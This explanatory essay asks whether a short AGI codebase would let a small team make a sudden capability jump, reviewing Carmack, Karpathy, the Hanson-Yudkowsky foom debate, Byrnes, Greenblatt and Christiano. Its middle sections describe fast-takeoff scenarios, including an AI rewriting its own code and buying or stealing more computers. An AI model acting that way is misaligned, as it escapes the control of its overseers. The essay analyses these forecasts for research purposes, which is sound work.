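# Whether a short general-intelligence codebase would let a small team produce a sudden capability jump

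## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and carry out any intellectual task a person can. Some programmers and researchers think the program behind such a system will turn out to be short. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, John Carmack said the code for AGI would probably run to "tens of thousands of lines of code, not millions". He described it as "code that conceivably one individual could write", unlike a new web browser or operating system. Carmack had been the lead programmer of the video games *Doom* and *Quake* and chief technology officer of the virtual-reality company Oculus, and he was then raising money for his own AGI company, Keen Technologies.

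Carmack guessed that fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope, but said nobody knew what they were. About half a year later, in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* (2023), he again estimated the program's length, this time at "a few tens of thousands of lines". He compared this with the Chrome browser's 20 to 30 million lines, which is more than one person could type in a lifetime. Even if he is right about the length, that alone does not settle whether a handful of people could write the program and suddenly overtake companies that own whole data centres, or whether someone could steal it.

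### Code, weights, data and compute

A modern AI system has four ingredients, and lines of code measure only one of them. The *codebase* is the human-written program that defines, trains and runs the system. The *training data* is the material the system learns from, which for a language model is mostly text. The *weights* are numbers, set during training, that hold what the system has learned. They start out random. The training program gives the model a piece of data, measures how badly the model predicted it, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. *Training compute* is the total arithmetic this process takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single operations such as additions and multiplications. Each use of the finished model takes further compute.

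A very small example shows the difference between the four. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) implements the method behind GPT models, the family that includes ChatGPT, in 200 lines of Python with no outside libraries. The training data is a list of 32,033 first names. The model has 4,192 weights, and a thousand training steps take about a minute on a laptop. Training lowers the model's prediction error from about 3.3, the level of random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37. The program then prints invented names such as "kamon" and "vialan". If the same code were trained on a file of short poems, it would produce something like short poems. Karpathy writes that a company building a commercial chatbot uses trillions of tokens (word fragments) of text, hundreds of billions of weights and thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI arithmetic) running for months.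 The company also adds many engineering refinements, none of which alters the core algorithm.

Karpathy's file opens with the note "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." A rough calculation indicates how much "everything else" covers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token. The toy model trains on about 7,000 characters, which takes around 200 million FLOP. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 10¹⁷ times as many. At the speed of the original script, that would take on the order of a hundred billion years. One reader of Karpathy's page reported a rewrite of the toy that was about 250 times faster, but at that speed the larger training run would still take hundreds of millions of years.

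The line count also depends on whether it includes the underlying software. Telmo Menezes raised this objection within weeks of the interview, in a mailing-list discussion that Clark (2022) had opened with *The code for AGI will be simple*. Menezes argued that a few lines of Python rely on decades of other people's programming, down to the operating system. Carmack concedes something similar, having told Dallas Innovates that the core source code of GPT-3, the image generator Imagen and the protein-folding system AlphaFold runs to thousands of lines each, on top of a large supporting framework. Menezes is right about the total labour, but relying on existing software does little to hold back a small group, because anyone can download the main frameworks for free. His objection is still a reason not to treat a low line count as proof that the underlying problem is simple.

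### Why the core could be short

The usual reason for expecting a short program comes from biology. Carmack argues that a person's entire DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, and the brain's share of it is perhaps 40 megabytes, "not tightly coded". An adult brain has up to 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to list individually, so the genome must instead specify rules by which the brain grows and learns, and experience must supply the rest. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, extends this idea into the hypothesis of a *simple core of intelligence*, a single compact, undiscovered learning algorithm that would suffice for general intelligence. At forty characters to a line, however, 40 megabytes is about a million lines of code, well above Carmack's figure of tens of thousands. Reaching his figure requires assuming that most of those megabytes are redundant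 or specify something other than how to learn.

### Small teams and discontinuities

A *small team* means up to a few dozen people with at most a few dozen top-end AI chips. Carmack's operation in 2022 was well within that limit. He had bought a quarter-million-dollar Nvidia workstation and mostly used it to run four variants of an experiment at a time. Keen raised $20 million that August. The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given date and the laboratories that build them.

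A *discontinuity* is a jump in capability far above the earlier trend, measured in the years of earlier progress it equals. If the best score on some test has been rising by five points a year, a new system that gains fifty points at once is a ten-year discontinuity. When progress compounds, gains are measured in multiples rather than points. Researchers often express an improvement in method as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If methods had been improving twofold each year, a single idea worth a 32-fold gain would be a five-year discontinuity, since 32 is five doublings.

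A scientific breakthrough need not be a discontinuity in this sense. Carmack expects the first real AGI to be something like a toddler, able to learn and interact but "can't even do multiplication". Such a system might be very important to science and still score far below existing models on ordinary tests. Any jump would come later, when somebody educated it and scaled it up. The definition also doesn't specify who makes the jump or how long their lead lasts. A laboratory with a hundred thousand chips, rather than a small team, could produce a ten-year discontinuity, and its rivals could match it within a year.

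### Four claims in one

Anyone who moves from "the code is short" to "a few people could suddenly pull ahead" is relying on four separate claims about the program:

- it is short to write;
- it is easy to find;
- it is cheap to train and run;
- it is hard for others to copy quickly.

A short program can be very hard to find. A line of forty characters, drawn from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard, has about 10⁷⁹ possible forms, and knowing that the line is short doesn't help anyone pick out the useful ones. People use ideas to guide the search, but Carmack says the ideas are missing, and he put his own chance of success at "a couple percent". Karpathy could reach 200 lines because other people had already discovered everything in them, and he still describes the file as the product of a decade-long obsession with simplifying. Writing out a known method has since become easier. In March 2026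 a reader of his page reported that a coding agent had written comparable versions of his program with high-level guidance and no hand editing.

Keen's own history supports the same conclusion. In Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), Carmack presents a robot that plays a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick, as a way to study unsolved learning problems. In July 2026 Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), left Keen to start his own laboratory. Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports that Sutton thinks current deep-learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas". One would expect four years of unresolved search if the program is short but hard to find, and equally if no short program exists, so the search does not refute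 the hypothesis.

A program's length doesn't determine its running cost either, since a three-line loop can occupy a data centre for a year. Carmack said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a human-level AGI would probably need thousands of GPUs to run, though the same machines might serve 128 copies at once. He imagined a price of $1,000 an hour at first, falling to a dollar an hour over a couple of decades. On those figures, a small team could write the program and have only about a hundredth of the chips needed to run it. Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, aims to build an agent that learns continuously on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. A small team could easily afford to run that if it worked. Oak Lab has not yet reached its goal and Carmack was guessing, so the cost of running a short program for general intelligence is unknown.

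A short codebase is easier to copy. Carmack compared the finished code to something out of a spy film, saying "it fits on this thumb drive and anyone could steal it." Rivals may also find the method independently. In his experience, the large laboratories could reproduce one another's work within a month or two of an announcement, which he attributed to their hiring from the same academic pool. But the companies had chosen to announce those results, often with a paper. An *algorithmic secret*, an unpublished method that gives its owner more capability per unit of compute, could last longer. How much longer depends on how much outsiders can infer from the product, and has little to do with the number of lines of code.

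### Which outcome needs which claim

The three outcomes that people worry about, or hope for, draw on the four claims differently.

| Outcome | Short to write | Easy to find | Cheap to train and run | Hard to copy quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden jump by someone | Not necessary | Not necessary | Yes, for the finder's own budget | Not necessary |
| A small team's jump and lasting lead | Yes, roughly | Yes, for a few dozen people | Yes, on a few dozen chips | Yes |
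| A serious theft risk | Helps the thief | No; difficulty adds to the prize | Yes, for the thief's budget | No; the stolen file must be usable |

A sudden jump by anyone requires the finder to own enough chips already, because taking several years to build a data centre would give everyone else time to catch up. A large laboratory could meet that condition even if the program were long and hard to find. A sudden jump also requires most of the gain to arrive in one step, which none of the four claims implies. Suppose Carmack's half-dozen insights exist. Capability would jump if a system with five of them were nearly useless and the sixth made it work. But if each insight brought its own improvement, capability would climb in stages, even though the finished program would be just as short. Carmack expects stages, with machines that behave credibly like animals well before any that match people.

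The claim that a small team could produce a sudden jump requires the most to be true. The team must find the program with few people and few experiments, train it on the chips it has, and then stay ahead of organisations with thousands of times the hardware, any of which could gain more from the same idea once they had it. Carmack accepts that one person might write the code but does not believe in a "fast takeoff", a rise to overwhelming capability too quick for anyone to respond. His reasons are that data centres take years to build and that he expects the software to depend too closely on particular chips and the connections between them for anyone to move it elsewhere easily.

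A program is a better target for theft if it is hard to discover but easy to use once stolen, since nobody gains much by stealing a method they would have worked out in two months. So "hard to copy" can mean hard to reinvent or hard to use once stolen. A small team needs its program to be both if its lead is to last, whereas theft is a serious risk when reinvention is hard and reuse is easy. Even then, the thief would have only the code. Carmack points out that whoever took the thumb drive would still have to build the right data centre and put the system through the right "life experience curriculum" before it was worth anything. On his assumptions, stealing a short program would mainly benefit a state or a large company that already had the machines.

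## Why do some researchers expect a small team to get there first?

Carmack expects a short program and a slow rise, but others who also expect a short program conclude that a few researchers could overtake the rest of the world within weeks, or within a year or two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, began a long debate about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and continued it in person in 2011. The institute later published the exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is their word for a rapid rise in which one AI project gets far ahead of all the others. In 2025 Steven Byrnes made a new case for foom that doesn't rely on self-improving AI, which was central to Yudkowsky's argument.

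### A brain in a box in a basement

Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for the event he expected. In his scenario, a small programming team, much like the AGI projects of 2011, finds some deep new insights, combines them with published work, and builds an AI smart enough to rewrite its own code. Each rewrite makes the AI better at rewriting itself, a cycle the mathematician I. J. Good had called an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought this process would take weeks or hours rather than years.

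He gave several reasons for such speed. A laptop chip of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, and he estimated the brain's rate at about two hundred. If a machine could do the brain's work a million times faster, it would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. It could also learn from what people had already put on the internet, run controlled experiments on its own thought processes, and buy or steal more computers.

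Yudkowsky tried to estimate how many insights the team would need. He started with the genome, as Carmack later did. He estimated that at least 90% of its 750 megabytes was junk and concluded that the brain was a simpler artifact than Windows Vista. He then compared what cognitive science understood with what it did not, using Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of cause and effect as the measure of one insight. He guessed that about ten more insights of that size remained, and probably not a hundred. When Hanson objected that the scenario needed a series of powerful insights, Yudkowsky said one or two might be enough. He based these numbers on impressions from wide reading and admitted that this part of his case was more intuitive than the rest.

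Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, and that a machine smarter than a million people would be dangerous. He also thought somebody should work on Yudkowsky's scenario in case it was right. But he doubted that one isolated project could get so far. He distinguished a mind's architecture, meaning its design, from its content, meaning its knowledge and skills. He compared this to building a city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes than New York. Few people would move there, because most of New York's value lies in the people already there and the specific things they do. A machine built by an isolated project would likewise have a better design but almost no content.

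Hanson's favourite precedent was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. Despite this unmatched head start in tools that improve tools, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool needs a few big insights and also thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools did too little to help the team improve them further, and that an AI that redesigned its own mind would not have that limitation.

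They also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson argued that companies rarely get far ahead because employees change jobs, people talk at conferences, and firms accept leaks in return for learning from others. Yudkowsky said his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish.

### Six reasons, and five against

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) reduced the dispute to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. He listed and answered six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting big ones.

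| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's answer |
|---|---|
| People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others (the common IQ factor). | Clever people marrying each other, skills that support one another, or overall brain chemistry could explain this. High scorers need not have a different brain design. |
| People make many systematic errors in reasoning. | Any mind trades accuracy against speed and cost. Cheaper computing will buy accuracy without a new design. |
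| Humans have completely dominated chimpanzees. | Humans accumulated knowledge through culture, with the help of language and free hands. Culture brings little benefit until there is enough of it. |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists. | Neither can people with low IQs, who have the same brain design as everyone else. Chimpanzees can't do simple jobs either, because most animals resist taking orders. |
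| The invention of science brought progress in many fields at once. | Science needed enough people in contact with one another. Brains did not change. |
| AGI researchers concentrate on architecture and share little content. | Most AI researchers collect small insights. One small group's interest in architecture is weak evidence that architecture pays. |

Yudkowsky based his case mainly on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species separated about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have built complex new machinery, and their brains have almost the same areas. So a modest change in design seems to have made the difference between poking sticks into anthills and doing physics. Hanson granted that something important had changed, probably the ability to pass on culture, and asked how many more changes of that size were still to come. Such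 a change has happened only once, so the comparison can't show how often it could happen again.

Hanson added five reasons of his own for thinking that powerful insights into architecture are rare:

- Studies of technical and economic innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements. Widely useful innovations are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them, and intelligence covers almost every mental task.
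- The first humans gained no immediate increase in the population they could support, only faster growth in it. The same was true of farming and industry. He inferred that each of these changes worked mainly by spreading innovations further and faster.
- Older AI researchers usually recognise a "new" architecture as a rearrangement of old ones.
- Eurisko, a self-modifying program that Yudkowsky admired, stopped improving. Its author, Doug Lenat, concluded that it knew too little, and went on to build Cyc, a huge database of facts that people entered by hand.
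- Most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. Recent ones owed most to combining many small contributions.

Hanson did accept one route to a sudden local jump, in which researchers learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy on a computer. The copy would be useless until it was correct, and would then work as well as a person. Yudkowsky compared an almost-correct copy to dialling 90% of a phone number, which does not reach 90% of the person. If computing were already cheap when the first copy worked, its makers could run many copies at once, though Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive at that point. Both men therefore thought a jump by one group was possible if there was a sharp threshold between useless and working, and hardware was cheap enough to exploit it. Byrnes later claimed that a different technology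 would meet both conditions.

The Jane Street audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. Hanson said that contrarians usually gain votes in such debates.

### How the predictions turned out

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson wrote a list of forecasts, so people who later scored their debate had to pick out incidental claims, and they disagree about several of them. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Hanson thought it was promising, but language models have far surpassed it. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before copies of human brains, and that looks right so far.

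Hanson predicted the field's development better than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky had compared AI projects to separate species that cannot exchange genes, and expected a project's improvements to stay with the project. Hanson expected designs to converge and improvements to spread. Designs have largely converged on the transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT models. Researchers now use it for text, images and speech, so improving it helps with all three.

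Hanson was also closer to the truth on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind roughly as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware. The modern era of AI began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on graphics chips so that it could be much larger than earlier ones. Training compute for the largest systems then doubled about every six months until 2020, which would have greatly surprised someone who relied on Yudkowsky's view.

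The dispute about content is harder to judge. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky counted this as support for his view. Hanson answered that his own view had always allowed narrow systems to advance quickly without much content. Language models, which are far more general, learn from a large fraction of everything people have written, and that fits Hanson's view better.

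Yudkowsky later said that events had shown his position to be too moderate. He was surprised that systems with such simple architectures began to generalise, and that they improved so quickly with more compute. He concluded that capabilities could rise fast without any self-improvement, and that AI might stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

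Karpathy's 200 lines are good evidence that the program could be short. But the simple design became powerful only after companies gave it enormous amounts of text and computing, so a short program has so far favoured the groups with the most chips. A small team would need a simple method that uses far less data and computing.

### Byrnes's case for a new kind of AI

Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works at the Astera Institute, thinks such a method exists. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he accepts that language models take vast amounts of computing and engineering, and says this is because they lack the simple core of intelligence. He expects that no amount of either will turn them into superintelligence, but doesn't defend that belief there. As a test, he proposes having an AI found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He reasons that some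 algorithm can do this because some people have.

Byrnes cites the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as proof that a better algorithm exists. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. He points to the small size of the genome and to how little time evolution had to alter the brain after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with that brain invented farming, science and rockets, although life on the savannah had not directly prepared them to do so. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Nobody has turned any of these theories into a program with human abilities, which would be possible if one were correct and complete.

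The same brain design also works for every occupation. Someone steering an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot, for example, gets noticeably better within a few hours. Byrnes thinks AI will learn each job too, so nobody will have to do development work to fit it to each industry. Economists usually expect people to do a lot of that work, and many AI researchers expect AIs to take it over. If Byrnes is right, a small team would avoid most of the engineering that now occupies large companies.

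Based on estimates of how much computation a brain performs, Byrnes guesses that a human-level AGI running at human speed would need about one consumer gaming graphics card, and that the same card could train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP for his AGI. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) and finish a training run in a couple of weeks. At realistic speeds, ten H100s would take about two months to perform 2 × 10²² FLOP, so his figures agree only loosely, but a small team could afford to run the chips for either period.

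Byrnes disagrees even more with most of his colleagues about how much research would remain once the method began to look promising. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years of research between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AIs take over AI research, has millions of person-years in the same interval. He starts counting around the point where the new method first does something clearly relevant to AGI that language models can't, and he expects reaching that point to take a lot of work.

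He expects little work afterwards because a brain-like system would have to build its abilities from nothing, whereas language models get most of theirs by imitating human text. Imitation makes language models useful early but, he thinks, also makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. He compares a brain-like system with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, which learned by playing against itself. Getting such a system to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and making it strongly superhuman took very little more. Developers could also improve a human-level AI in obvious ways, by enlarging it, speeding it up, copying it and combining what the copies had learned. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

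Byrnes expects the rise from unimpressive to superintelligent to take between zero and two calendar years. At the lower end, it could happen in a single training run within the same week. He doubts that the developers would have released a product by then, or even made much use of the system themselves, so outsiders would have little warning. He thinks the method is probably 5 to 25 years away but says nobody knows.

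Byrnes's argument does not require the program to be easy to find. He stresses that people have searched for decades and spent billions of dollars, and concedes that technologies this profitable seldom lie undiscovered for long. He also expects that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it to train a superintelligence. A small team could stay ahead only if it finished before the others understood what it had. Its chances therefore depend heavily on the estimate that the rise would take zero to two years. If it took ten, cheap training would help the team's rivals at least as much as it helped the team.

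### More effort or less difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a simple relation for comparing such forecasts in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter, points out that the rate of progress is, by definition, optimization power divided by recalcitrance. The equation predicts nothing by itself, and its terms have no agreed units. But it separates two ways progress could suddenly speed up. Progress would become 100 times faster if effort grew 10,000-fold while AI became 100 times harder to improve, or if effort stayed the same and the difficulty fell to a hundredth.

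People who expect automated research to produce a fast rise in capability think each improvement will be harder than the last, but that AIs will do so much research that progress accelerates anyway. Bostrom also relied mainly on increased effort. He described a "crossover", the point after which a system does most of the work of improving itself, so that every gain increases the effort that goes into the next one.

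Byrnes thinks the field is working on the wrong kind of system, and that once somebody has the right one, the remaining steps will be easy for an ordinary number of ordinary researchers. Bostrom also allowed for this, noting that recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving a system) could be very low if one last key insight arrived when everything else was ready. Byrnes thinks self-improvement could still happen but, unlike Yudkowsky, expects it only to shorten an already short period. He argues that an AI good enough to transform AI research would have become so through an ability that carries over to every other field, so the critical stage would already be over.

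A small team's chances are much worse if research speeds up because more effort goes into it than if it speeds up because the remaining problems get easier. AI systems that do research run on chips, so a company with a hundred thousand chips can run far more of these systems than a group with thirty chips. That advantage matters less if the problems get easier, because little work is left to do.

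Grace found the case for low difficulty weak. She wrote that a last missing insight is conceivable but seems rare in large projects, and that Bostrom had given no reason to expect it of intelligence in particular. She also asked why an AI would reach human level without having already read most of the internet or used a lot of hardware, if these were such easy ways to improve. Byrnes answers this kind of objection by arguing that some ingredient has to be the slow one, and that it must let a system do impressive work yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of anything that fits. His argument only shifts the burden of proof, since nobody knows what the algorithm would look like or where its developers would get stuck.

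### Greenblatt's probabilities

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that developers would have an inefficient version of the new method long before an efficient one. At first, the method might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, though it would already beat them at some tasks. Closing that gap would take a good deal of research, and in the meantime whoever owned the largest computers could make the inefficient version work. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

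Greenblatt also denied that a simple core means quick development. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research to reach their present level. Arguing further against Byrnes, he estimated that a tenfold increase in compute moved AlphaZero up by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. At that rate, going from a skilled player to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times more compute. Byrnes regards this step as trivial, and for a large company it may be. But a small team that had used all its chips for two weeks to reach the skilled level would need them for more than a year to do even 30 times as much computation.

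Another commenter argued that because natural selection works by small changes that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate innovations, perhaps 20. An AI with only some of them should already do something, so capability would climb in stages. Someone else replied that people who copy a finished machine need not follow the order in which it was developed. Engineers developed the steam engine through cruder machines that all worked, but anyone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes himself answered that a partial system would not impress anyone who already had language models, so the impressive stage would come only when the work was nearly done.

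Greenblatt put the chance of the basement scenario at about 3%. In this scenario, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger and better-funded group creates powerful AI. He assumed that other groups are not deliberately holding back for a long period, for instance because of regulation. He said he would go slightly higher in a formal forecast, out of respect for people who think the scenario is more likely.

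Greenblatt's 3% covers a narrower event than the one Byrnes describes. If twenty people with twenty chips took eighteen months to get from an AI that was only a curiosity to superintelligence, Byrnes would be right and the 3% would not cover it. Greenblatt gave no figure for that slower version, but he put the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress at about 10% before AIs can fully automate AI research, and about 20% before extremely powerful superintelligence. He equated two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in method. Both probabilities include jumps by the largest companies, so the chance that a small team makes one must be lower.

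Greenblatt's evidence included the enormous sums that companies were investing in AI by 2025. He said that people who expect a gradual rise had predicted this, while the basement view predicts almost nothing about investment, and Yudkowsky in particular had not expected large economic effects beforehand. He judged the evidence about twice as likely if the gradual view is right. Someone who had given the two views equal chances should therefore lower the basement view from 50% to about 33%, and someone who had been 90% confident in it should still be at about 82%. Greenblatt called this a modest update. It has to be, because Byrnes can accept that language models are very valuable and still think that something else will overtake them.

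### Are language models the relevant kind of system?

Byrnes says he disagrees with most AI safety researchers because they expect language models to develop into superintelligence and he doesn't. If they are right, capability will keep coming from large computers, large staffs and steady improvement, as it has recently, and a group with thirty chips is too far behind to catch up. If Byrnes is right, another technology will replace language models, and the recent pattern may not apply to it.

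Greenblatt is less committed to language models than this suggests. He thought that if AGI arrived before 2035, there was about a 65% chance that language models would basically have scaled up to it, or at least to full automation of AI research. For superintelligence, his rough figure was 30%. He expects a fairly gradual rise even with a new method, since new technologies usually start crude and tend to work first at large scale. So he and Byrnes differ most over whether the history of language models is evidence about what would follow them. Greenblatt uses it to estimate how fast a successor would improve. Byrnes has since studied where language models' gains came from, and argues that the reasons their improvement was long and expensive would not apply to brain-like AI.

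Progress in 2026 has challenged Byrnes's premise. In Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, from early that year, he withdrew his earlier prediction that language models would "plateau". He said chess engines haven't plateaued either, since they keep getting better at chess. He supposed that how much language models could do would have surprised him if he had been made to guess beforehand, but he still thought there were things they would never do as well as people. Over thousands of years, millions of humans invented language, science and a global economy without outside instruction. He doubts that millions of language models in a sealed box would do anything similar, because what they work out while running stays in their limited context window and does not become part of their weights.

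He also said that language models struggle more the further they get from anything in their training data. But he conceded that they can work through practically any new Olympiad mathematics problem, because they have seen tens of thousands of published ones and generalise well enough from those. The sealed-box claim is narrower and is consistent with that, since solving one problem is different from building up new fields for centuries without human help. The claim is also very hard to test.

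In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) asks how new the method behind AGI would have to be. He arranges the history of AI as a family tree, from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer in 2017 to the reasoning models of 2024, and asks where AGI would branch off. He thinks it will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. The later the branch, the more of the frontier laboratories' code, training data and expertise would carry over, and the smaller an outsider's chance of getting there first. Even if AGI branched off early, the laboratories would keep their advantage in hardware because, as Greenblatt noted, the owners of data centres built for language models could switch them to the new method.

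## Is a short program easy to find, and who would find it?

The length of an AGI program is a poor guide to how long it will take to find. Computers store programs as strings of bits (zeros and ones), so there are 2ⁿ possible programs n bits long. One kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, is about 25 lines of code. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of that size, a number with 2,409 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

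That count exaggerates the difficulty, because many different programs do the same job. A programmer can rename variables or reorder some steps without changing what the program does. But even if only 300 of the 8,000 bits had to be right and the rest could be anything, someone trying programs at random would still need about 2³⁰⁰ attempts, or 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### Searching with and without clues

In 1973 Leonid Levin, a Soviet mathematician, described a systematic way to search through all programs, for any problem whose answers a computer can check. The search goes in rounds, and each round takes twice as long as the one before. Within a round, a program's share of the time halves with every extra bit of its length, so short programs get the most. If some program of n bits produces and checks an answer in t steps, the search will succeed within

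total time ≤ C × 2ⁿ × t

where C is a constant that depends on the computer. The searcher doesn't need to know n or t beforehand. But the cost doubles with every bit. Take a program of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters, that runs for a million steps. Even if C is 1, the bound is about 10³⁶ steps, and a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40 billion years. For a learning algorithm, t would be far more than a million, because it has to include enough training to show whether the algorithm learns.

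People write programs much longer than 100 bits every day, because a half-right program often does something useful and helps them decide what to try next. Suppose an 8,000-bit program consists of 400 pieces of 20 bits each, and each correct piece visibly improves the program. Each piece has about a million possible forms, so finding all 400 takes at most about 420 million tries. If the program improves only when both pieces in a pair are correct, the search takes up to 2 × 10¹⁴ tries, which a large computer could still manage. If it improves only when all the pieces in a group of ten are correct, the search takes up to 6 × 10⁶¹ tries, which is too many for any computer.

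The program is equally long in all three cases, but the difficulty of finding it depends on the largest step somebody has to take without any sign of being on the right track. Useful partial versions make the search easy, but they also make capability climb in stages rather than in a sudden jump. If the whole gain comes with the last piece, nobody is likely to find the pieces by trial and error.

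A small team could avoid this dilemma if it had clues that were not themselves useful products. For example, a method might do well on a toy problem that nobody would pay to solve, or a mathematical argument might suggest the next piece. Byrnes expects researchers to get such clues from the brain.

### Must a powerful predictor be complicated?

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved that very powerful predictors can't be very simple, which seems at first to rule out a simple core of intelligence. He considered programs that read a sequence of bits and predict the next bit. A predictor has learned a sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Legg showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of roughly n or more.

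Every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor itself. For any predictor, we can write a program that runs it and prints the opposite of each bit it predicts. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, and the predictor is wrong about every bit the program prints.

Being able to learn from data doesn't exempt a short program from Legg's result, because Legg's predictors already learn from the sequence they are predicting. But Legg required success on every sequence up to a given complexity, including those constructed to defeat the predictor, while a general intelligence has to cope only with the sequences it actually meets. A person would also fail Legg's test if a machine ran a copy of their brain and always did the opposite of what the copy predicted.

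If a predictor is already trained, its complexity includes what it absorbed from earlier data. Karpathy's 200 lines take up several kilobytes, while 200 billion weights stored at two bytes each fill 400 gigabytes. Legg's bound applies to the whole trained system, whether a programmer or the training data supplied the complexity. A short codebase is therefore compatible with the theorem as long as the system has a great deal to learn from.

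Legg also proved that for any fixed set of axioms, there is a level of power above which nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor is that powerful, even if it is. Researchers looking for a very general learning algorithm should therefore expect to rely on experiments as well as proofs.

### Christiano's argument from crowded fields

If partial results guide the search, they also attract other searchers. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone would build a slightly worse AGI first. He thought this weaker AGI would change the world almost as much as the real one. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it doubled within a single year. On this view, AI would already have visibly changed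 the world before any one group could overtake everyone else.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for gradual progress. Hanson argued largely from how innovation works, as many small insights add up, while Christiano relies more on competition. Debating Yudkowsky online in 2021, Christiano said that doing something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that more people work on a problem when the returns are bigger. He expects big improvements to take more work in fields that more people have already searched. Small ideas sometimes have big effects, but mostly in fields that people neglect because the first results are worth little. The Wright brothers had few competitors for this reason. Their aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered commercially, and aviation became an industry in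 the process.

Yudkowsky replied that a predecessor with 95% of the ideas often has far less than 10% of the effect. He used Bitcoin as an example, suggesting that no cryptocurrency released a year earlier had nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. He also thought core research often gains little from having more than about fifty people, which would reduce a large laboratory's advantage.

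His main example was again the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano's answer, which differs from Hanson's, is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, so there was no selection pressure to produce a chimpanzee a tenth as good at science as a person. Companies do select AI systems for usefulness, and should find the useful intermediate ones if they exist. That seems right for methods companies are already developing, but it is less reassuring about a method they have ignored because its early versions look useless.

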